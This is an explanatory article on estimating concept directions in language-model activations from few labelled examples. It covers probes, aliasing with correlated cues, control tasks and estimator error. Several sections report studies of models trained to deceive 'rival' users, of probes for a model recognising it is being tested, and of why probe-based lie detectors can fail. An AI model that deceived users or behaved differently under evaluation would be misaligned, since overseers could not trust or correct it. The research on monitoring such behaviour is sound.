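# Finding causal directions in model activations from few labelled examples

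## Directions in activations, and what makes one causal

A language model processes text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The further a vector lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present in the text. A researcher who knows the direction can measure the concept inside the model, and can sometimes change the model's behaviour by changing the vector. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists applications of both kinds, such as detecting lies with simple classifiers and editing a model's internal state to make its answers more truthful. It also says that nobody has yet shown such editing to be a reliable, central technique.

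Finding a direction usually takes labelled examples of the concept, which are often scarce. A few dozen examples cannot determine a vector with thousands of entries. Even a direction that tracks the concept closely may not be causal, because the model may not use it.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It contains d numbers, where d ranges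 from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. For the text "The capital of France is" in a model with d = 4,096, the activation at the last token in a middle layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. The remaining layers use it, together with the activations at earlier tokens, to predict the next word.

The individual numbers in that list rarely mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate is special, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector w of length 1, and the value of an activation h along it is the dot product w·h. The idea is older than transformers. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives an example from the word vectors of the 2010s, where the step from "walk" to "walked"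 is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", so the same direction marks the past tense of both verbs.

The linear representation hypothesis extends this observation to neural networks in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the form in which networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input, such as "is written in French". The activation for an input with several features is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some.

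The strong version has known exceptions. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), some models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles and use them for calendar arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday result, testing whether activations that fall between two days reflect movement around the circle or a shift caused by the surrounding text.

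The weak version has a lot of support and is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. The dataset alone can matter a great deal. In their survey, a well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one collection of king-and-queen analogies and fell below 30% on a larger one. A researcher with few labels also needs this narrower form, because general support for the hypothesis does not settle whether a particular concept has a direction at a particular layer.

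### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding a direction is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations. It computes w·h + b, where b is a constant, and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero. Training adjusts w and b but doesn't change the model. In a well-known example, recounted by Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations contained the information about the board in both cases, but the first labels did not match a direction in the model.

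Probes would be easier to interpret if every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, and models appear to store more features than that. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, although those features are absent. These false readings are called interference. Setting negative readings to zero afterwards removes the interference if only one feature is active at a time. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero and no method can recover them.

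Superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, and non-linear readouts recover such features better than linear ones. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two features in one dimension, where a linear readout can explain at most half of each feature's variance, but a simple non-linear readout explains nearly all of it when the features are rarely active. A linear probe's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

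A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tackles superposition without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and how to write each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called an SAE feature, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from input to input. One well-known feature, from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers raised its strength, the model's text turned towards the bridge. SAEs appeal to researchers with few labels because the dictionary replaces an unlimited choice of directions with a finite list of candidates.

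### Why a few dozen labels leave the direction open

Suppose a researcher has 40 labelled examples and d is 4,096. A direction w fits the training data perfectly if w·h equals +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. This gives 40 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others, the equations have solutions, and the solutions form a space with 4,096 − 40 = 4,056 dimensions. The researcher can therefore alter a perfect probe in 4,056 independent ways without changing its score on any training example. The altered probes can point in almost any direction and classify new text in opposite ways.

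The same arithmetic holds if the researcher assigns the labels at random, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the concept is in the activations. Probes can overfit in this way even with far more data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label, and that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. In a control task, they give each word a random label and check how well the same kind of probe predicts those labels.

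Testing on held-out examples exposes most of the arbitrary solutions, but it can't expose a direction that tracks something correlated with the concept in both the training and test data. To pick a good direction in the first place, the researcher has to add an assumption, for instance about the shape of the noise or how few features matter.

### Three claims about a direction

A researcher who says that a direction "represents" a concept may be making any of three claims. The first, prediction, is that the value along the direction separates positive examples from negative ones. The second, control, is that changing the value changes the model's output in the expected way. The third, use, is that the model's output depends on the concept through this direction when nobody intervenes. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation, from input to activation, from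 its use, from activation to output. Shi and colleagues have a finer scale of six levels, from information merely being present to an account that predicts the results of new interventions.

A probe can support only a claim about what a direction predicts, and even that claim can be wrong. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3, a Google model. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. On held-out science questions, the false answers now lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones. The researchers think it plausible that the direction had been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary conversation that is nearly always the true answer,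 so a normal test set would not have revealed the difference.

To show that a direction controls a model's output, a researcher has to intervene on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. They then took features that ranked high on both of two longer lists. Removing 16 of these flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When the team ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between the shared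 and probe-only features was smaller (12% against 8.5%). The evidence that the shared features have a larger effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much larger it is.

Changing a direction can also affect the output in the opposite way from what the hypothesis predicts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a small model at a stage of training when it scored below chance on a forced-choice task. A linear direction distinguished inputs with a repetition from inputs without one, so it was a possible cause of the errors. If it were the cause, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the researchers subtracted the direction once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. The first drop is only about eight prompts out of 300, which is weak evidence on its own, but none of the results in the series showed the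 increase that the hypothesis predicted.

Even if adding a direction to an activation changes the output, the model may not use that direction when it processes ordinary text. A large enough addition can push the activation to values that ordinary text never produces, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to how the model normally handles the concept. The architecture does not prevent this. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that although each layer adds its output to a running sum, a vector inserted at one layer passes through non-linear steps in every later layer, so its effect on the output must be measured rather than inferred from the sum.

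A direction is causal if the model uses it, which requires that the concept changes the value along the direction and that later layers read that value. Later layers read a value if what they compute depends on it as it varies within its normal range. *Talking Heads* describes a mechanism of this kind in two language models, where earlier layers write features into a subspace of a few dimensions and later layers read them out.

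The second condition can fail even when the concept is easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could accurately decode the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contain the objects, but those activations had no influence on the answer, apparently because the model no longer passed their content to where it forms its output. In the middle layers, the activations influenced the answer even though probes could barely decode the count from them.

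### A toy model

A model with two axes, u and v, is enough to distinguish these claims. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Along u, the activation is y plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Along v, it is a formatting cue plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.04. The cue, which might be whether the text is a bulleted list, equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the other 10%. The model's output margin, its score for the positive answer minus its score for the negative one, is the activation's value along u, so v has no effect on it.

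| | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe with its threshold at zero | 84% | 90% |
| AUC (chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Change in the value when y goes from −1 to +1 and the formatting stays the same | 2 | 0 |
| Change in the output margin when the value rises by 1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe on v, the axis that the model does not use, is more accurate than the probe on u. The noise along u has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the signal, and moves 16% of examples across zero. The noise along v is so small that nearly all of that probe's errors come from the 10% of examples in which the cue is wrong. By AUC, the probe on u is slightly better. The probe on v also matches the model's answer in 77% of examples, so neither accuracy nor correlation with the output proves that a direction influences the output.

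A positive example might have the value 0.7 along u and −1.1 along v. The margin is 0.7, so the model answers correctly, but the probe on v classifies the example as negative. Subtracting 2 along u lowers the margin to −1.3 and flips the model's answer. Adding 2 along v raises the value along v to 0.9 and flips the probe's classification, but leaves the margin at 0.7.

Small samples can make v look even better. The cue matches every label in 12% of random samples of 20 examples, and v then separates the sample perfectly. With the threshold at zero, u perfectly separates only 3% of random samples of that size. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not fix this, because even with unlimited data v reaches 90% accuracy and u reaches 84%. Examples where the cue and the label disagree distinguish the two axes, because the probe on v is almost always wrong there, while the probe on u is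 as accurate as it is elsewhere.

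## Choosing examples that separate the concept from its correlates

In the toy model, the two axes can be distinguished only by examples where the formatting cue contradicts the label. If a labelled set contains no such examples, the concept and the cue are aliased, which in statistics means that the study's design makes their effects impossible to separate. Fitting a probe for the concept is then the same calculation as fitting one for the cue, so both give the same direction. More examples of the same kind make the estimate of that direction more precise but do not show which property it tracks.

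Labelled datasets often contain unintended cues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a dataset of texts written by people or by ChatGPT. One SAE feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The activations came from the last token, and the AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same data also responded most strongly to punctuation.

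### What a few disagreements are worth

In the toy model, a few examples where the cue and label disagree can change a probe substantially. The discriminant direction is the best direction for separating two classes with the same Gaussian spread. Because the toy model's axes are independent within each class, the weight on each axis is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. Along u, this is 2/1 = 2. Along v, it is 2/0.04 = 50 if the cue always equals the label. If the cue equals the label in 90% of examples, the class averages along v move in to 0.8 and −0.8, and the variance within a class rises to 0.40 because the cue now varies too, so the weight falls to 1.6/0.40 = 4.

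| Training examples in which cue and label agree | Weight on v per unit of weight on u | Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 2 | 99.7% | 18% |
| 75% | 0.63 | 95% | 64% |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Four disagreeing examples out of 40 (the 90% row) cut the relative weight on v from 25 to 2, but the result is still a poor probe for the concept, since it gets most disagreeing examples wrong. Adding ten thousand more agreeing examples would push the weight back towards 25. A researcher who wants the axis u has to collect disagreeing examples until they make up half the set, or weight each of the four nine times as heavily and accept a noisier estimate.

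The better direction will score lower on ordinary text. Where the cue is right 90% of the time, the probe from the 90% row scores 92% overall and the balanced one only 84%. Scoring the examples where the cue and the concept disagree separately avoids this problem, and very few of them are needed to choose between two candidate probes. On five such examples, the probe on v gets every one wrong, while the probe on u has a 97% chance of getting at least three right.

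### A truth probe fitted only where the model is honest

Aliasing can change what a safety test appears to show. Some researchers have proposed detecting deception with truth probes, which read from a model's activations whether something is true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that aliased labels can make such a probe score below chance on a deceptive model, which could naturally be taken as evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

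The study uses a game in which the system prompt states the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, which changes on every trial so that no letter has a fixed meaning. The true value and the prescribed answer are therefore always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials.

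Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely, and then fitted two probes for the true value at the last token of the prompt. One was fitted on about 350 ally trials, and the other on 700 trials of both kinds. On about 150 held-out rival trials, the ally-only probe had an AUC of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, and the mixed probe had an AUC of 1.000. The ally-only probe therefore ranked almost every pair of trials the wrong way round, as a detector of the prescribed answer would. Because the true value and the prescribed answer are opposites on rival trials, the same probe has an AUC of 0.994 when scored against the prescribed answer.

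The ally-only probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42 but collapsed in the later layers, whereas the mixed probe was perfect from layer 4 onwards. The final-layer collapse occurred in all five setups where reward training had produced a reliable deceiver, across three model families, with ally-only AUCs of at most 0.056. In two other setups, the model had learned to give rivals one fixed value, which was false about half the time, and the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Aliased labels therefore don't always cause a collapse, but they don't determine which property the probe will follow on examples where the two differ.

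At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed and ally-only probe directions was 0.53 to 0.59, so the mixed probe isn't the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, which would give −1. But the mixed probe was trained on twice as many examples, in addition to having labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the true value was still linearly decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

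The probe might also be reading a stored copy of one token, because the prompt states the value outright. In a second version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two queue lengths under a stated rule. A mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16 and perfectly by layer 24, which is evidence against copying. This version used a model instructed to deceive, which lied on only some of its rival trials. Three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably on the task failed.

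Jayabahu also added the mixed probe's direction to the activations, to see whether the reward-trained Gemma would begin telling rivals the truth. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Jayabahu then tested a copy of Gemma that was instructed to deceive rather than trained. On rival trials where the flag was 1, its share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% as different multiples of the mixed direction were added at layer 32. The ally-only direction had a larger effect, moving the share between 16% and 93%, even though the mixed probe was better at reading the truth from the activations.

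This near-null result doesn't prove that the model ignores the true value, because adding the same vector on every trial pushes the model towards one answer, "the flag is 1", rather than towards truth in general. Jayabahu notes that such a test can't distinguish a truth feature that the model uses from a bias towards one value. A longer vector, 2.18 times the length of a typical activation, did make a reward-trained Qwen model truthful on 57% of the rival trials where the flag was 1. The paper states two other limits. Its main results come from a single game with one-letter answers, and mixed fitting needs labelled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may not have.

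### Matched pairs, and what counts as one example

A contrast pair is two texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In the toy model, changing the label but not the formatting moves the activation only along u, so the average difference within pairs gives that axis. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used only sixteen pairs to build a probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each pair presented the same task once as a user's request and once as a test, with matched length, style and topic.

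Pairing examples removes only the cues that both members of a pair share. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the same yes-or-no question appears twice, answered once with the letter A and once with B. Unless "yes" is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, the letter is correlated with the answer. The study also compared its probes with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, which is a quick check for such cues.

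The wording that expresses the concept is harder to remove, because it differs within every pair. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and wrapped the same task texts in all 36 combinations. Within one combination, a single task text gave nearly the same direction as the whole set of texts (cosine 0.99). Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37. Hundreds of task texts in one wording therefore gave little more information about the concept than a single text, and only new wordings added much.

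The choice of wording can even reverse a conclusion. Noël used each direction to score four sizes of one model family, to test whether larger models scored higher. The correlation with size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the combination. How much each extra row adds depends on how the researcher builds the set. In another team's pairs, whose texts varied in form, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set, so the extra rows mattered.

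A study should therefore report how many independent sources (wordings, authors, templates or datasets) its examples come from, and its test split should hold out whole sources. In Jayabahu's supplementary experiments, probes for whether a prompt contained an instruction to deceive had AUCs of 0.989 to 1.000 when test rows came from the same game episodes as training rows. The AUCs were 0.66 to 0.95 when whole episodes and wordings were held out together, although that split also left fewer rows for training.

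### Crossing the concept with a suspected cue

If a researcher suspects a cue, the direct remedy is to collect examples of all four combinations of concept and cue. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that separate evaluation prompts from ordinary use. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, with free-form user messages, so format and purpose vary together. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user messages as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test as free-form evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

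| Training data | Benchmark questions | Free-form evaluation prompts | User messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format almost perfectly. Length could not explain this, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone also had almost no effect. Some rewritten questions at first contained a filled-in answer, which introduced another cue. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

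The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Every user message, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, and no evaluation prompt did. Format varied independently of purpose, but the source of the text still matched the label. A probe that had learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics would produce much the same row, and the opening line of a dialogue contains little besides its topic that would mark it as an evaluation. A stronger design would take both user messages and evaluation prompts from each of several sources.

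### Labels from the world and labels from behaviour

A label can record a fact about the world, such as the true value of the flag, or something the model did, such as lying. In the toy model, labels taken from the model's answers match the probe on u every time, but not the probe on v. Labels from behaviour thus favour directions close to the output, including unwanted ones such as a general tendency to say yes. Labels from the world avoid this problem, but they become noisy wherever the model doesn't know the fact.

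The two kinds of label can also be confounded with each other. Because the reward-trained Gemma always gave the prescribed answer on rival trials, Jayabahu could not tell whether the ally-only probe was tracking the prescribed answer or the one the model was about to give. A similar problem arises when a researcher trains a probe to detect instructions to lie and then interprets it as a detector of lying. Suppose honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d₀ under honest instructions and d₁ under deceptive ones. On trials where the two instructions call for different answers, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" then agree a fraction ½[(1 − d₀) + d₁] of the time. This fraction was 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, with rates of 12% and 69%, and 100% for Gemma-2-9B, which obeyed both instructions every time.

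A researcher can also use the agreement rate to decide how much data to collect. Getting 25 disagreements takes, on average, 100 trials if the labels agree 75% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. If the labels always agree, no number of trials is enough, and the researcher has to change the task.

### Testing on another format

Testing on held-out data in a new format can expose a cue that is present throughout the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 on sentences translated into French because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

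A new test set can contain cues of its own, and a quick way to check for them is to run a classifier on the words alone. On a widely used set of 400 evaluation and deployment prompts, Noël found that word counts alone separated the classes with an AUC of 0.993. A high probe score on that set is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents internally.

The probe should also stay fixed while the test data change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new ally-only probe for each. The probes' AUCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so most of the apparent change in the model came from refitting the probe.

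### Control tasks

The best-known check on probes tests for memorisation, a different failure from aliasing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. It then ran the control task described earlier, which gives each word a random tag that a probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

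Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which needs no learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The original control is also less useful with few labels, because a memorising probe can beat chance only on words it saw in training, and forty examples cover few of the words in a test set. Control accuracy will therefore be near chance, and selectivity will add little to ordinary held-out accuracy.

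Random labels are still useful for measuring the score a meaningless direction gets. Noël took the contrast pairs from a published study, swapped the two members of randomly chosen pairs, and recomputed the direction. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the score was the best over all layers, and the best of many tries is high even by chance.

A control task can't detect a real correlate that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. In the toy model, fully random labels reduce both probes to 50% accuracy, which gives the probe on v a selectivity of 40 points and the probe on u only 34. The probe on v scores higher, even though the model uses u and not v, because the cue really is in the activations.

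If the researcher has recorded a suspected cue, a more targeted control can test whether a probe relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed hidden states from models' step-by-step reasoning. The suspected cue was a state's position in the reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between the labels and the states. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

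In the toy model, shuffling the labels separately within the bulleted and the unbulleted examples leaves the probe on v at 90%, a selectivity of zero. The probe on u falls from 84% to 72%, a selectivity of 12 points, so this control correctly favours u. The control still needs some examples where the cue and the label disagree. If they always matched, shuffling within each format would leave every label unchanged, and both probes would have a selectivity of zero.

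## Estimating one direction, and how many labels it takes

Standard estimators can give very different directions from the same labelled examples. In the toy model, the direction that best separates the classes lies further from u, the axis the model uses, than the difference between the class averages does. When there are few labels, sampling error can also move the estimate away from the true direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the estimate can be off by more than 60 degrees while the probe's AUC stays above 0.99.

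### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the mean difference, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples, μ₀, from that of the positive ones, μ₁:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

In the toy model, δ = (2, 1.6).

The discriminant direction also takes the noise into account:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a d × d matrix that describes how activations vary around their class average. In the toy model, this means dividing by the variances from the previous section (1 along u and 0.4 along v), which gives w = (2, 4).

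The table compares these directions by their separation, which is the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class.

| Direction | Separation, in standard deviations | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 2.00 | 1 |
| v alone | 2.53 | 0 |
| Mean difference (2, 1.6) | 2.93 | 0.78 |
| Discriminant (2, 4) | 3.22 | 0.45 |

The discriminant achieves 10% more separation than the mean difference by leaning further towards the formatting cue, but it does not always lean that way. If the two variances were swapped, the discriminant would be (5, 1.6), and its cosine with u would be 0.95. The discriminant gives more weight to whichever axis has less noise relative to its signal, and that need not be the axis the model uses.

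The third estimator, penalised logistic regression, chooses w and a constant b to minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)|w|²

where the sum runs over the training examples, hᵢ is an activation and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The first term is small when examples lie well on the correct side of the boundary. The second penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and data are plentiful, logistic regression converges on the discriminant direction.

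When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the mean difference can still be computed and has nothing to tune, although it may be noisy. The discriminant formula can't be used, because the estimated Σ has no inverse. Logistic regression without a penalty has no solution either, because some w separates the training data perfectly and making that w longer always lowers the first term.

The penalty restores a unique solution, which has the form

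w = (1/λ) Σᵢ yᵢqᵢhᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that the fitted probe gives to the wrong label for example i. The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations. Under a strong penalty, all examples in a class have nearly the same qᵢ, and w points along the mean difference. Under a weak penalty, the examples closest to the boundary dominate, and w approaches the direction found by a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Choosing λ thus means choosing how far to average over all the examples and how far to rely on a few difficult ones. A researcher with ten positives can rarely spare any to make that choice by validation.

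### Why estimating a full covariance fails

With d = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from forty examples, twenty in each class, has rank at most 38, so the estimated variance is zero along at least 4,058 independent directions. Adding a small constant to every variance makes the matrix invertible, but the inverse gives the largest weights to directions along which these forty examples happened not to vary.

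*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares Fisher's discriminant with naive Bayes for two Gaussian classes. Naive Bayes keeps the variance of each variable but treats all covariances as zero. Under broad conditions, it greatly outperforms the discriminant when the number of variables grows faster than the number of examples. In the limit, the discriminant can do no better than guessing. Even when the correlations are real and useful, estimating them badly can give a less accurate classifier than ignoring them.

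Adding a constant to the variances gives a compromise between the discriminant and the mean difference, and a larger constant moves the result closer to the mean difference. A researcher can also estimate the covariance from unlabelled activations, because the total covariance of a mixture of both classes differs from Σ only by a multiple of δδᵀ. This difference changes the length of the discriminant vector but not its direction. In the toy model, the total covariance matrix has variances 2 and 1.04 and covariance 0.8. Using it in place of Σ gives about (0.56, 1.11), which is parallel to (2, 4).

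Labels are therefore needed only to estimate δ, if the unlabelled text comes from the same mixture as the labelled text. The estimate of δ still contains error, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ magnifies any error along low-variance directions.

### The weights that read a signal are not the pattern it makes

The gap between the mean difference and the discriminant is an instance of a general result. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, set it out for brain recordings, where researchers often train linear classifiers and want to interpret the weights. Suppose an activation is

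h = a·s + noise

where s is the strength of the signal and the vector a is its pattern, the change in the activation when s rises by 1. If the noise has covariance Σ, the linear weights that best recover s are proportional to Σ⁻¹a. They are parallel to the pattern if the noise is equal in all directions and uncorrelated, but in general they are not.

A variant of the toy model shows the difference. It omits v and adds an axis z that contains no information about the label but shares noise with u. Both noises have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The mean difference is (2, 0), because z has the same average in both classes. The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8). The negative weight on z cancels some of the noise in u and raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. A researcher who interpreted the weights directly would wrongly conclude that z encodes the concept.

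Multiplying the discriminant weights by Σ recovers the pattern. Computing the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's output is equivalent and needs no separate estimate of Σ. In the example, z has zero covariance with the output. Neuroscientists routinely use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applied it because classifiers often cancel correlated noise by giving weight to brain sources that contain no relevant signal.

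The conversion removes weights that only cancel noise, but it doesn't remove features that correlate with the label. In the original toy model, it converts the discriminant (2, 4) to the mean difference (2, 1.6), which still includes the formatting cue because the cue varies with the label.

The pattern also does not show how the model reads the concept. It describes how the activation changes with the label, but labels alone cannot determine which weights later layers apply to the activation. Those layers are also readouts, and their weights may cancel noise in the same way. Intervention experiments would have to test which of the two vectors steers a model better.

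### The sampling error of the mean difference

Even the mean difference can be a long way off when labels are few. The estimate from n₁ positives and n₀ negatives is δ̂ = δ + e, where e is an error that averages zero. Its covariance is Σ/n₁ + Σ/n₀, so its expected squared length is tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the within-class variances over all d dimensions. When the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, very little of it falls along any particular one, and e is nearly at right angles to δ. By Pythagoras, the expected cosine between the estimate and the truth is then roughly

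|δ| / √(|δ|² + tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Suppose |δ|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 20, with the noise spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions. The standard deviation in each dimension is 0.1, so the true direction separates the classes by ten standard deviations. The table gives the expected results for different numbers of labels. The last column compares two estimates made from separate samples of the same size.

| Positives | Negatives | Cosine with the true direction | AUC on new examples | Cosine between two independent estimates |
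|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.58 | above 0.999 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.85 | above 0.999 | 0.71 |

Two directions estimated from separate sets of ten examples per class would each have a nearly perfect AUC but would be very different from each other. A test example's noise is spread over 2,000 dimensions, so little of it falls along an estimated direction. An estimate with a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the true direction therefore still separates the classes by 4.5 standard deviations.

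Extra negatives help only up to a limit, because they reduce 1/n₀ but not 1/n₁. Ten positives with unlimited negatives give the same accuracy as twenty of each. In this example, reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 170 examples per class. The other way to reduce the error is to rule out most dimensions in advance, as sparse methods such as the Lasso do.

The formula is an approximation, and the cosine will vary widely between samples if a few directions contain most of the variance. The estimated difference is also too long on average, because its expected squared length is |δ|² plus the error term. In the example, the estimate is about 2.2 times as long as the true vector with ten labels per class, and about 1.2 times as long with a hundred.

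*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) observed this shrinkage in steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. As the number of contrastive examples grew, the raw difference became shorter but steering improved. Vectors from small datasets also worked best at lower steering strengths. This fits the formula, since these vectors are longer and noisier. A large gap between the class averages of a small sample is therefore not good evidence of a strong direction.

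### A handful of positives and many negatives

Safety monitoring often has thousands of examples of ordinary behaviour (negatives) and very few of the behaviour a developer is worried about (positives). Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how much the extra negatives help. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations, and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set with one containing 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty.

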